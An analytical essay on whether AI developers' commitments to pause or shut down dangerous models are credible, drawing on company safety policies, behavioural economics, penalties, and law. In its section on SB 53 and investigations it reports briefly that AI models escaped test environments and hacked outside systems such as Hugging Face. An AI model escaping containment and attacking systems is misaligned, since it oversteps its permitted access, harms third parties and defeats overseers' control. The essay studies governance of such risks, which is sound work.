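When the evidence is inconclusive, whether the promise applies depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a developer promises to stop if a model has more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the best evidence puts the chance between 0.1% and 10%. The developer must stop if it has to show that the chance is below 1%, but it can continue if someone else has to show that the chance is above 1%. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) put the burden on the company, which committed not to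 train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable.

I would be easy to conclude that the burden should always fall on the developer, since it created the risk.

But Karnofsky thinks a developer that stopped alone in the grey zone would look alarmist, because it couldn't show anyone what had frightened it. Its rivals might find it easier to raise money and recruit. Promising to close for good is riskier still, because the developer can't start again if later evidence is reassuring. This suggests using the strict burden of proof for a pause and asking for more evidence before a permanent shutdown.

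### Pressure on the people who judge

Karnofsky also says that under the old policy he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, he thought it would have had to pause or slow down, perhaps for years, because it had no realistic way to get the required security ready in time. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

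His account helps his own case for the new policy, so it deserves some caution, but it is more believable because it is awkward for an Anthropic employee to admit. It also points to a drawback of harsh promises that the model in the previous section left out. A developer with more to lose if the trigger is met has more reason to decide that it hasn't been. A promise to close would therefore put the people assessing the trigger under more pressure than a promise to pause did.

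Later events fit his account only in part. Less than nine months after dropping the pause, Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold, which would have been much harder to say under the old rules. But METR thought the public report in August had understated the acceleration, even though no pause depended on it by then, so a company can evidently understate such a finding for reasons other than avoiding a pause.

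One option is to have outsiders judge whether the promise applies, and outside review has already been useful. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its February 2026 argument that the company's models posed very little risk of automating research catastrophically. METR (2026) then expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

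But Anthropic has been able to limit what METR publishes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, though it didn't remove anything. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave far more access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, which METR regretted.

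Finding independent reviewers is also difficult. Karnofsky notes that many Anthropic employees share social circles with AI safety researchers and could become major donors to the nonprofits best able to do the reviews. Anthropic chooses its reviewers, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval. The trust has been able to request a review itself since April 2026, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it didn't request one for the August report.

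More importantly, these reviewers only comment. A promise to shut down would require an outside body to decide that the trigger had been met, and the developer to accept that decision. Independence would deal with the pressure Karnofsky felt, but outside judges could still be unsure whether a developer had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic looked to have crossed the threshold already. Her colleagues had been less sure about July. Outside judges would still need a rule for what to do when they can't tell whether the trigger has been met.

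### Experiments on stopping

Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested whether people stop when they should. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play a finance executive at a troubled company. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told them that the chosen division had since done well or badly, and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two. Being responsible for a bad decision made students put more money behind it. Those who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million, while the other groups gave the previously chosen division roughly $8 million to $9 million on average.

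The effect isn't reliable in every setting. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) found little sign of it in seven comparisons with 365 people.

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) studied something closer to a promise in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*. Managers in a simulated product launch tended to stick with the product even after seeing figures that showed it was failing. Stopping was more likely if they had committed in advance to a stopping rule or if someone new took over the decision. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people were less likely to persist if they had set a minimum target beforehand or if they expected others to judge them on how they decided, whatever the outcome.

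Stopping rules can also make people quit too early. In *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, Heath (1995) found that people set budgets for projects and often quit once they had spent the budget, even when finishing would have paid off.

These experiments support writing the trigger early and giving the decision to someone who didn't start the project. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer are both co-founders. But the experiments apply only partly to AI companies. The participants were playing with imaginary money, usually alone, and had no colleagues whose jobs depended on the decision. More importantly, the product in the experiments was failing, and stopping would have helped the company. An AI developer that closes to keep a constraint may be giving up a very profitable model for the benefit of other people. A stopping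 rule that helps managers see their own interest more clearly may not be enough to make them act against it.

### Firm limits and discretion

Since a trigger can go off when it shouldn't, a developer might want an escape clause. Economists have studied when to allow one, mostly in work on central banks and saving.

Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, modeled a government that hands control of interest rates to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government can still overrule the banker, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. In ordinary times, overruling isn't worth the penalty, so the banker acts freely. After a severe shock, overruling would be worth it, so the banker avoids being overruled by giving the government enough of what it wants. Lohmann found that the best penalty is above zero, so that the government isn't free to do as it likes,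 but low enough that it can still step in.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied a person who knows they will be tempted to overspend but may also have a real need for the money. Nobody else can check whether the need is real. Under fairly broad conditions, the best rule is a minimum amount of saving with no exceptions. This is hard on someone with a real emergency, but someone who was merely tempted could also use any exception for emergencies. The person should have less freedom the stronger the temptation is compared with how much real needs vary.

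The numbers from the previous section show how the two results fit together. Weakening the constraint produces a gain of 60 and a harm of either 100 or 40. Only the developer knows which harm applies, and it counts only half of that harm when deciding. With full discretion, it always carries on, which causes a net harm of 40 when the harm is 100. With a firm limit, it always shuts the project down, which gives up a net gain of 20 when the harm is 40. The firm limit is better if the chance of the greater harm is more than one in three.

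An escape clause that the developer has to pay to use does better than either a firm limit or full discretion. As with the penalty in the previous section, any cost from 10 up to just under 40 leads to the right decision in both cases. But if pressure makes the developer count only a fifth of the harm, the cost has to be between 40 and 52. If the developer ignores the harm entirely, no cost leads to the right decision in both cases, and the choice is again between a firm limit and full discretion.

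An escape clause that carries a penalty suits a developer that still cares a good deal about the harm and has a lot to learn about it. A firm limit is better for a developer under extreme pressure. In Lohmann's model, the government overrules the banker when it most wants to, and it wants to because the economy needs it. A developer on the edge of bankruptcy also badly wants to carry on, but its desire to do so is no evidence either way about whether its model is safe. A developer could combine the two by fixing a minimum set of safeguards that it will never go below and allowing itself exceptions above that minimum, each with a penalty.

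### Three escape clauses

AI companies' escape clauses mostly cover what their rivals do. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed one for a developer that slows down while its competitors rush ahead. The developer could keep scaling up its models if it believed the risk from others was unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, board and government authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

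The developer would judge for itself whether it had met those conditions, so in that sense it could use the clause whenever it wished. But it would have to announce that its models are dangerous, which could bring in regulators and drive away staff. This makes the clause the closest of the three to Lohmann's costly override. The requirement also creates a problem in the grey zone, because a developer that doesn't know whether its models are dangerous can't honestly say that they are. Karnofsky still supports the idea behind the clause but would now soften that language. He also doubts that using the clause would alarm anyone, and if he is right, the announcement would do little to deter a developer from using it.

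Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a different clause. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, which presumably means more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was preparing another version of the framework.

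OpenAI can use this clause only after a rival releases a system, and outsiders can check whether one has. That is an advantage over a clause that depends on the developer's beliefs. But many companies release powerful models, so OpenAI may rarely have to wait long, and it decides which systems are high-risk and which safeguards are comparable. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks. Once a dangerous system is available, OpenAI can argue that a second one adds little risk, which is a form of the replaceability argument. And if its safeguards need only be better than the rival's, they only have to exceed those of the least careful developer in the industry.

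Anthropic instead made no general promise to delay, and listed the situations in which it would in Appendix A of version 3.0. The commitments are the same in version 3.4, which was still current on December 2, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It can stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

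These commitments don't apply until Anthropic has the evidence, so it doesn't need to invoke anything to escape them. Neither promise to delay applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, and Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind would treat a pause as an opportunity. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A later version added that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision entirely to the company.

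It is also unclear whether the November announcement brought these commitments closer to applying. They cover "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its research threshold. But one route to that threshold now depends on the pace of progress across the whole company. Anthropic says it has met the threshold but has not named a model that did. It could give up much of its freedom to decide when the commitments apply by reversing the burden of proof, so that it had to delay unless it could show an outside reviewer that a careless rival was close behind.

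## What makes the promise costly to break

If a developer has plainly met its trigger and carries on anyway, how much breaking the promise hurts it depends on who notices, whether they can penalize it, and how the penalty compares with what it gains by continuing. Few penalties look large beside the income of a leading AI company. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, noted that Anthropic was reportedly nearing $20 billion in annual revenue in early 2026, or about a million dollars every 26 minutes.

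### Reputation and staff

The main penalty for breaking the Seoul commitments is embarrassment, and research on climate targets suggests that this penalty can be weak. Jiang and colleagues studied 1,041 companies that had set targets to reduce their emissions by 2020. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that 88 of them disclosed missing their targets. Another 320 targets "disappeared" because the company stopped reporting progress or postponed the goal. The researchers were able to estimate results for 117 of these companies and found that 63% would have failed.

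The researchers found press coverage of only three of the companies that disclosed a failure. According to Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets?*, missing a target had no effect, on average, on share prices, press coverage, environmental and social ratings or shareholder proposals. Announcing the targets had often brought good publicity and better ratings, and the companies had those benefits whether or not they met the targets, like the person in Kavka's puzzle who keeps the million dollars without drinking the toxin.

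Companies that openly admitted missing a target seem to have suffered more. FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear all did so and got bad press, and shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz then fell relative to the market. Three cases don't prove much, but other companies could reasonably conclude that it is safer to let a target lapse quietly. A developer that had promised to close couldn't do that so easily, since reporters would notice that it was still open. It would be better off denying that it had met the condition for closing, or replacing the promise with a milder one beforehand.

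AI companies have a patchy record of keeping their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments about safety, security and public trust, which most of them made in 2023. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence, published by the companies before the end of 2024, that each company had kept them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Every company had reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. But the companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights from theft, which is expensive and attracts few customers, and 11 of them scored zero.

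These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company might protect its weights well but have good security reasons not to disclose how. But the White House set up no way to check, so the public can't tell that company apart from one that ignored its promise.

Vague wording also protects companies by making it hard to show that they broke a promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the published safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, for Anthropic, was 34%. They didn't check whether the companies followed their policies. Often nobody could have checked, because most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development.

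In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies. The best grade for safety frameworks was a B-, and two companies failed. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic still came first overall, with a C+. If people judge a company against its rivals, it can weaken its promises without losing its reputation, as long as the rivals are no better.

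Reputation gives a developer some reason to keep its promise. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. A damaged reputation would probably hurt an AI developer most in hiring, because relatively few people can do its most important research and its rivals would gladly employ them. If enough of them left over a broken promise, the developer could lose more than it would from any fine under current law.

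But employees first have to find out about the breach, and then be willing to act. In early 2026, Anthropic updated its policy on reporting breaches of the RSP, adding channels for reports and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. That helps employees find out about breaches, but making them willing to act is harder. Those who hold shares would lose a lot of money if the developer closed, so many of them might be relieved to see it break its promise.

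### Money staked in advance

Economists have tested a more direct penalty by letting people put their own money at risk. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered some customers an account they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, so the restriction was its only real attraction, yet 202 of the 710 customers offered it signed up. After a year, average savings in the group assigned to receive the offer had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group.

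The bank allowed exceptions for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and moves out of the area, but customers had to produce documents such as a hospital bill. After six months, no customer had used an exception. AI companies, by contrast, decide for themselves whether circumstances justify using their escape clauses.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tried a harsher contract with smokers, also in the Philippines. Smokers paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned all the money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed. Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 signed. Those offered it were about 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test. The difference persisted in surprise tests at 12 months, when nobody still had money at stake.

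Still, 66% of the smokers who signed failed. Those who passed had built up an average of about 1,080 pesos by the end, compared with about 280 for those who failed. Larger stakes may have helped people quit, or people who were succeeding may have felt safer paying in more.

In John (2018), *When Commitment Fails*, customers of another Philippine bank promised to make regular deposits toward an expense such as school fees and chose their own penalty for failing. If they fell three deposits behind, the bank closed the account and gave the penalty to charity. Of 423 people offered the account, 114 accepted. On average, the offer raised savings at the bank by 429 pesos in a few months, while the control group saved 27. But 55% of those who opened an account defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage.

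About 80% of customers had chosen the smallest penalty the bank allowed. John thinks many of them underestimated how large a penalty they would need. Bad luck is a less likely explanation for the defaults, because it would have caused them throughout the savings period, but more than half of the defaulters never made a second deposit.

A penalty that is too small can be worse than none, because the person breaks the promise anyway and also suffers the penalty. In John's model this happens to anyone who even slightly overestimates their future self-control, since they choose the smallest penalty they think will work. Take the developer from the earlier example, which stood to gain 60 by causing harm of 100. If it will count only half the harm when the time comes, it needs a penalty of at least 10. If it expects to count 55% of the harm, it will think a penalty of 5 is enough. It will then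 break its promise, cause the harm and incur the penalty of 5, and anyone who relied on the promise will be worse off too.

John also found that, among people with inconsistent preferences, those more aware of their weakness were less likely to sign up but chose larger penalties if they did. If developers are similar, one that offers a small penalty may be overconfident, and one that refuses any penalty may be well aware of its weakness. Outsiders should therefore ask for a much larger penalty than the developer proposes. Large penalties can work. In a study by Kaur and colleagues that John cites, data-entry workers could choose contracts that halved their daily pay if they missed a target. They met the target 97% of the time, though they had also set themselves cautious targets.

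Companies differ from savers and smokers, mostly in ways that make penalties less effective. A smoker who fails the test loses their own money, but executives who break a company's promise can leave shareholders to pay. Quitting is good for the smoker, while shutting down mainly benefits people outside the company. The bank also had a simple test, but a developer can argue for months about whether it has crossed a threshold. However, companies employ lawyers and forecasters, so they may be better than individuals at predicting what they will do under pressure.

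A more basic problem is that a developer under economic pressure may have no money to pay the penalty. John's bank could always collect the minimum penalty because customers had to deposit at least that much at the start. A developer could similarly post a bond with a trustee while it still had plenty of money. But the bond would have to be enormous to matter. Gallagher gives OpenAI's valuation as $730 billion, and a tenth of that is $73 billion. Locking up that much cash would also bring on the crisis the promise was meant for.

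Founders could instead place their shares with a trustee and forfeit them if the company broke its promise. This would use no cash, and the stake would grow with the company. Because the shares would be worth little if the company closed, the founders would lose most of their fortune whether they kept the promise or broke it, and would no longer gain by carrying on. But other investors would still want the company to continue, and founders would need unusual confidence in whoever decided whether the company had broken its promise. None of the promises described so far is backed by such a bond or forfeit.

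### How a policy becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer doesn't, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar laws in New York and Illinois.

A $1 million fine is trivial for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. The total would depend on how courts count violations, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as one. If a developer promised to stop training a model but continued for 100 days, a court might find one violation or 100. Even 100 maximum fines would come to less than two days' revenue. California is still deciding how to implement the law, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the state's choices to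 affect AI governance around the world.

A developer can also avoid the fine by changing its framework first. SB 53, as passed in 2025, allows this, provided the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The developer then has to follow only the new version. It would break the law if it carried on past its trigger and then rewrote the trigger, but not if it rewrote the trigger before carrying on. Legislators could close this gap by requiring a delay before a looser rule took effect, as Kydland and Prescott suggested for economic policy.

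Developers also choose which of their promises to put in the legally binding document. Gallagher, writing about the Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, reports that Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* shortly before SB 53 took effect. It is much thinner than the RSP and defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. On Gallagher's account, the commitments that bind Anthropic legally are vague, and its detailed commitments have no legal force.

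Larger fines might make this worse, because a cautious lawyer will then advise the company to promise less, and SB 53 lets the company decide most of what it promises. The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended this approach, arguing that AI is changing too quickly for politicians to write good standards. Gallagher agrees that politicians shouldn't write the technical rules, but doesn't want the companies to write them either. In US accounting, an independent board of experts writes the standards under a federal regulator's oversight. A similar body for AI could require every developer to state when it would stop. In March 2026, however, the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks at the federal level.

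The European Union's penalties are much larger. Its AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose the most serious risks to assess and reduce those risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or about 11 days of sales. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, which could cost far more.

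Companies that sign the EU code may also rewrite their frameworks if they record what they changed and why. But the duty to reduce serious risks comes from the Act, so they can't remove it by editing their policy. An EU regulator could object that a new framework was too weak, whereas under SB 53 California would mostly be limited to checking whether the company had followed it. Neither law requires a developer to close.

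The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. This covers false statements about current practice, such as claiming to have run a test that never took place. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because the company may have meant it at the time and later changed its mind. The FTC would need evidence that the company never intended to close, and would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers.

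The FTC has objected when companies changed their policies retroactively. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, then rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information it had already collected. A company can usually change such a policy for future customers if it tells them. A developer could probably drop a promise to shut down in the same way, and few customers would complain because they would keep their service.

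The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally obtains an order first and can seek heavy penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019, about a month's revenue, after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order on privacy. A developer might therefore have to mislead people twice before it faced a fine on that scale.

Investors can also sue a company that misleads them, and their damages depend on how far the share price falls, so this penalty grows with the company. But it may discourage a developer from keeping a promise to shut down, because the share price would probably collapse if the developer kept the promise and rise if it broke it. A developer that meant to keep its promise would need to warn investors very clearly before they bought shares.

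### Alleged breaches and investigations

Companies sometimes report minor breaches themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and that some of its tests hadn't been designed to establish the safety margin its policy required. It judged that the risk from these and two other lapses was minimal. It responded by improving how it tracked compliance and by loosening the rules in that month's new version of the policy. That was probably sensible, but it shows how easily a company can resolve a breach by changing the rule.

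The Midas Project has accused other companies of more serious breaches. According to Gallagher, xAI published a policy in August 2025 saying it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, before SB 53 took effect, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

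In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity risk. Gallagher argues that this rating required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI said its policy was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the policy was not ambiguous. Before the release, nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to decide what the policy required.

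The same month, Google released an improved version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations after any material increase in performance, but at first it told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied. Google later said it had done additional evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe.

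In September the Midas Project, a campaign group, alleged that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 itself, though this is not a legal finding. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models. This is a cleaner test of the law than the dispute over Codex, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

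SB 53 also didn't cover an incident much more serious than a late report. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law's author, Scott Wiener, called the gap a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to toughen it.

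Federal and European regulators have since turned their attention to the two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies so it could compare the companies' public statements with their conduct. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

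Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the same two companies as soon as that month. The Commission has reportedly asked so far about how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research of this kind. If they are right, a developer could break its safety promises during testing without facing EU fines.

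## Keeping investors' interests out of the decision

A penalty leaves the decision with people who profit from carrying on, and tries to outweigh what they would gain. A firewall gives the decision to people who wouldn't gain. To put this in terms of the earlier model, let *g* be the share of the gain G that reaches the person who decides. With no penalty, that person weakens the constraint if

gG > wH.

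In the earlier example, the developer stood to gain 60, counted a harm of 100 as only 50, and continued the project. Someone who received only half the gain would compare 30 with 50 and close it. If the gain and the harm both grew tenfold, they would compare 300 with 500 and still close it. A firewall can therefore keep working as the stakes rise, unlike a fixed penalty.

A firewall also makes the promise easier to believe. When a founder with billions of dollars in shares promises to shut the project down, outsiders have to judge the founder's character. They need less faith if the person making the promise would lose no money by keeping it.

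But people with too little to gain may close when they shouldn't. If the harm is really 40, closing is a mistake, but someone who receives a tenth of the gain would compare 6 with 20 and close anyway. Someone who receives nothing would close over any harm, unless they cared about the project's benefits to others. An ideal trustee would own no shares in an AI company but would still care about the patients its models might help.

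Money is also only one reason to want a project to continue. An executive without shares could still lose their job, their reputation and years of work if it shut down.

### Giving up the right to profit

The most familiar way to keep investors' interests out of a decision is to give it to a nonprofit. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann wrote that a nonprofit may earn a profit but may not pay it out to the people who control it. He called this the nondistribution constraint and thought it mattered most where buyers can't judge what they are getting. For example, someone who pays a charity to feed people abroad will rarely find out whether the food arrived. The owner of an ordinary company could send less food and keep the difference. A nonprofit's managers have less incentive to do this, according to *Roles of Public, Private, and Nonprofit Enterprise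 in Human Services*, because the constraint limits how much they can personally gain.

Hansmann's theory seems to fit AI companies in one respect, because the public can't easily tell whether a company has cut a safety test short. But the donors in his theory want the thing they can't check, so they favor a supplier they trust to provide it. AI customers may not do the same, since many of them may not care about the test, and many of the people it protects never buy the product.

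The theory also does not easily explain some ordinary organizations. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) points out that most dental practices are for-profit, though patients can hardly judge the work, and that nonprofit universities thrive even though students can now learn a great deal about them from rankings.

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) showed in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* that even a completely selfish founder might choose nonprofit status. In a simplified version of their model, customers pay in advance, and the price depends on the quality they expect. The founder then chooses the actual quality, *q*, which no contract can specify. Each improvement in quality costs more than the last. The founder of a for-profit company keeps whatever money is left as cash, while the founder of a nonprofit can enjoy it only as perks, such as shorter workdays, longer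 vacations and nicer offices. A dollar of perks is worth only *d* dollars of cash to the founder, where *d* is less than 1.

Suppose the founder also suffers a little from poor quality, through a guilty conscience or a worse reputation, and that each extra unit of quality relieves this by an amount *b*. The founder will then choose the quality at which

d × c′(q) = b,

where c′(q) is the cost of one more unit of quality. For a for-profit owner, d is 1. A nonprofit founder has a lower d, gives up only perks by spending more on quality, and so provides more of it.

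Customers foresee this and pay the nonprofit more. Let *N* and *F* be what is left after costs in the nonprofit and the for-profit company, and *n* and *f* the quality each provides. The founder prefers nonprofit status if

dN + bn > F + bf.

The founder's easier conscience and the higher price that customers pay a trustworthy supplier must together make up for the founder being unable to take the profit in cash.

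For example, suppose b is 2, d is 0.5, a quality of q costs q²/2, and customers pay 10 for each unit of quality they expect. The for-profit company provides a quality of 2, charges 20, spends 2 and has 18 left. The nonprofit provides a quality of 4, charges 40, spends 8 and has 32 left. The founder's total is 24 with the nonprofit (half of 32, plus 2 × 4) and 22 with the for-profit company (18 plus 2 × 2), so the founder is better off with the nonprofit.

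Now suppose customers would pay another 10 for the product whatever its quality. The totals become 29 with nonprofit status and 32 without it, so the founder prefers to make a profit. Nonprofit status halves the value of every dollar to the founder, including dollars that don't depend on trust. If AI models become valuable mainly to buyers who care little about safety, developers will find it increasingly hard to afford nonprofit status. The need for outside investment makes the problem worse, because a pure nonprofit can't sell shares.

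### OpenAI's board and its staff

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for the first investors. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap did less than it might seem to keep investors' interests out of a shutdown decision, because someone who had put in $10 million could still make up to $1 billion and would want the project to continue until they reached that limit.

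The stronger safeguard was the nonprofit's board, which controlled the subsidiary. It could order a project stopped and dismiss the chief executive. Its independent directors held no equity, and investors could not vote to remove them.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The reasons reportedly included safety concerns (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, and nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days the board agreed to bring Altman back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

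Microsoft had leverage over OpenAI without a vote. It had the money to hire OpenAI's staff and the computers for them to use, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it also had the rights to continue the work if OpenAI disappeared. Many OpenAI employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at roughly $86 billion.

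The economist Glaeser (2002) argued in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms* that nonprofit boards rarely answer to anyone outside, and that nonprofits therefore often come to resemble cooperatives run by their workers. OpenAI's rules kept investors from controlling the board but did not protect it from employees who shared in the profits. Fan and Nguyen, writing in a Harvard law journal, link the friction on the board to the pairing of a nonprofit with a for-profit company.

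The episode is an imperfect test of a promise to shut down. The board hadn't ordered any project to stop, and it gave the staff almost no explanation. The law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Employees would also have lost much more in a shutdown than in 2023, when the prospect of losing a popular boss and a share sale was enough to make them revolt.

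OpenAI changed its structure again in October 2025. It had proposed that the nonprofit give up control, but dropped the idea after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to consider a public purpose as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the corporation's directors.

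OpenAI no longer has a cap on profits. Longterm Wiki reproduces the company's statement that its foundation now holds ordinary shares and that all stockholders gain from any rise in value in proportion to what they own. The foundation started with about a quarter of the company. Its directors can't keep the proceeds for themselves, but a charity that hopes to give away billions of dollars will have less to give if the company closes.

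OpenAI's agreement with Delaware's attorney general made some of its safety rules stricter. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On paper, this clearly keeps investors' interests out of those decisions, but the power to halt a release doesn't amount to a promise to end a project.

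Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that he doubted the new directors were more constrained than those of 2023. He said Altman had selected the board, and nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the company's board. Fried expected the directors to behave sensibly for now, but thought people should judge the structure over decades. He also wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen any terms that got in the way of selling shares to the public.

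### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. It told investors in its October 2026 filing that it must balance their financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Because this duty doesn't put safety first, it would allow the company either to close or to decide that closing would cost investors too much. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, not the people a dangerous model might harm.

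Buyers of Anthropic's public shares will have little control over the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes or the election of directors. The filing is less clear about what the company would sacrifice for safety. Nolan reports that it warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that insurers may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. But Mowshowitz thought it played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices. According to him, it also says the business will lose to its rivals unless its models help build their successors. An investor could reasonably conclude that Anthropic intends to keep developing AI.

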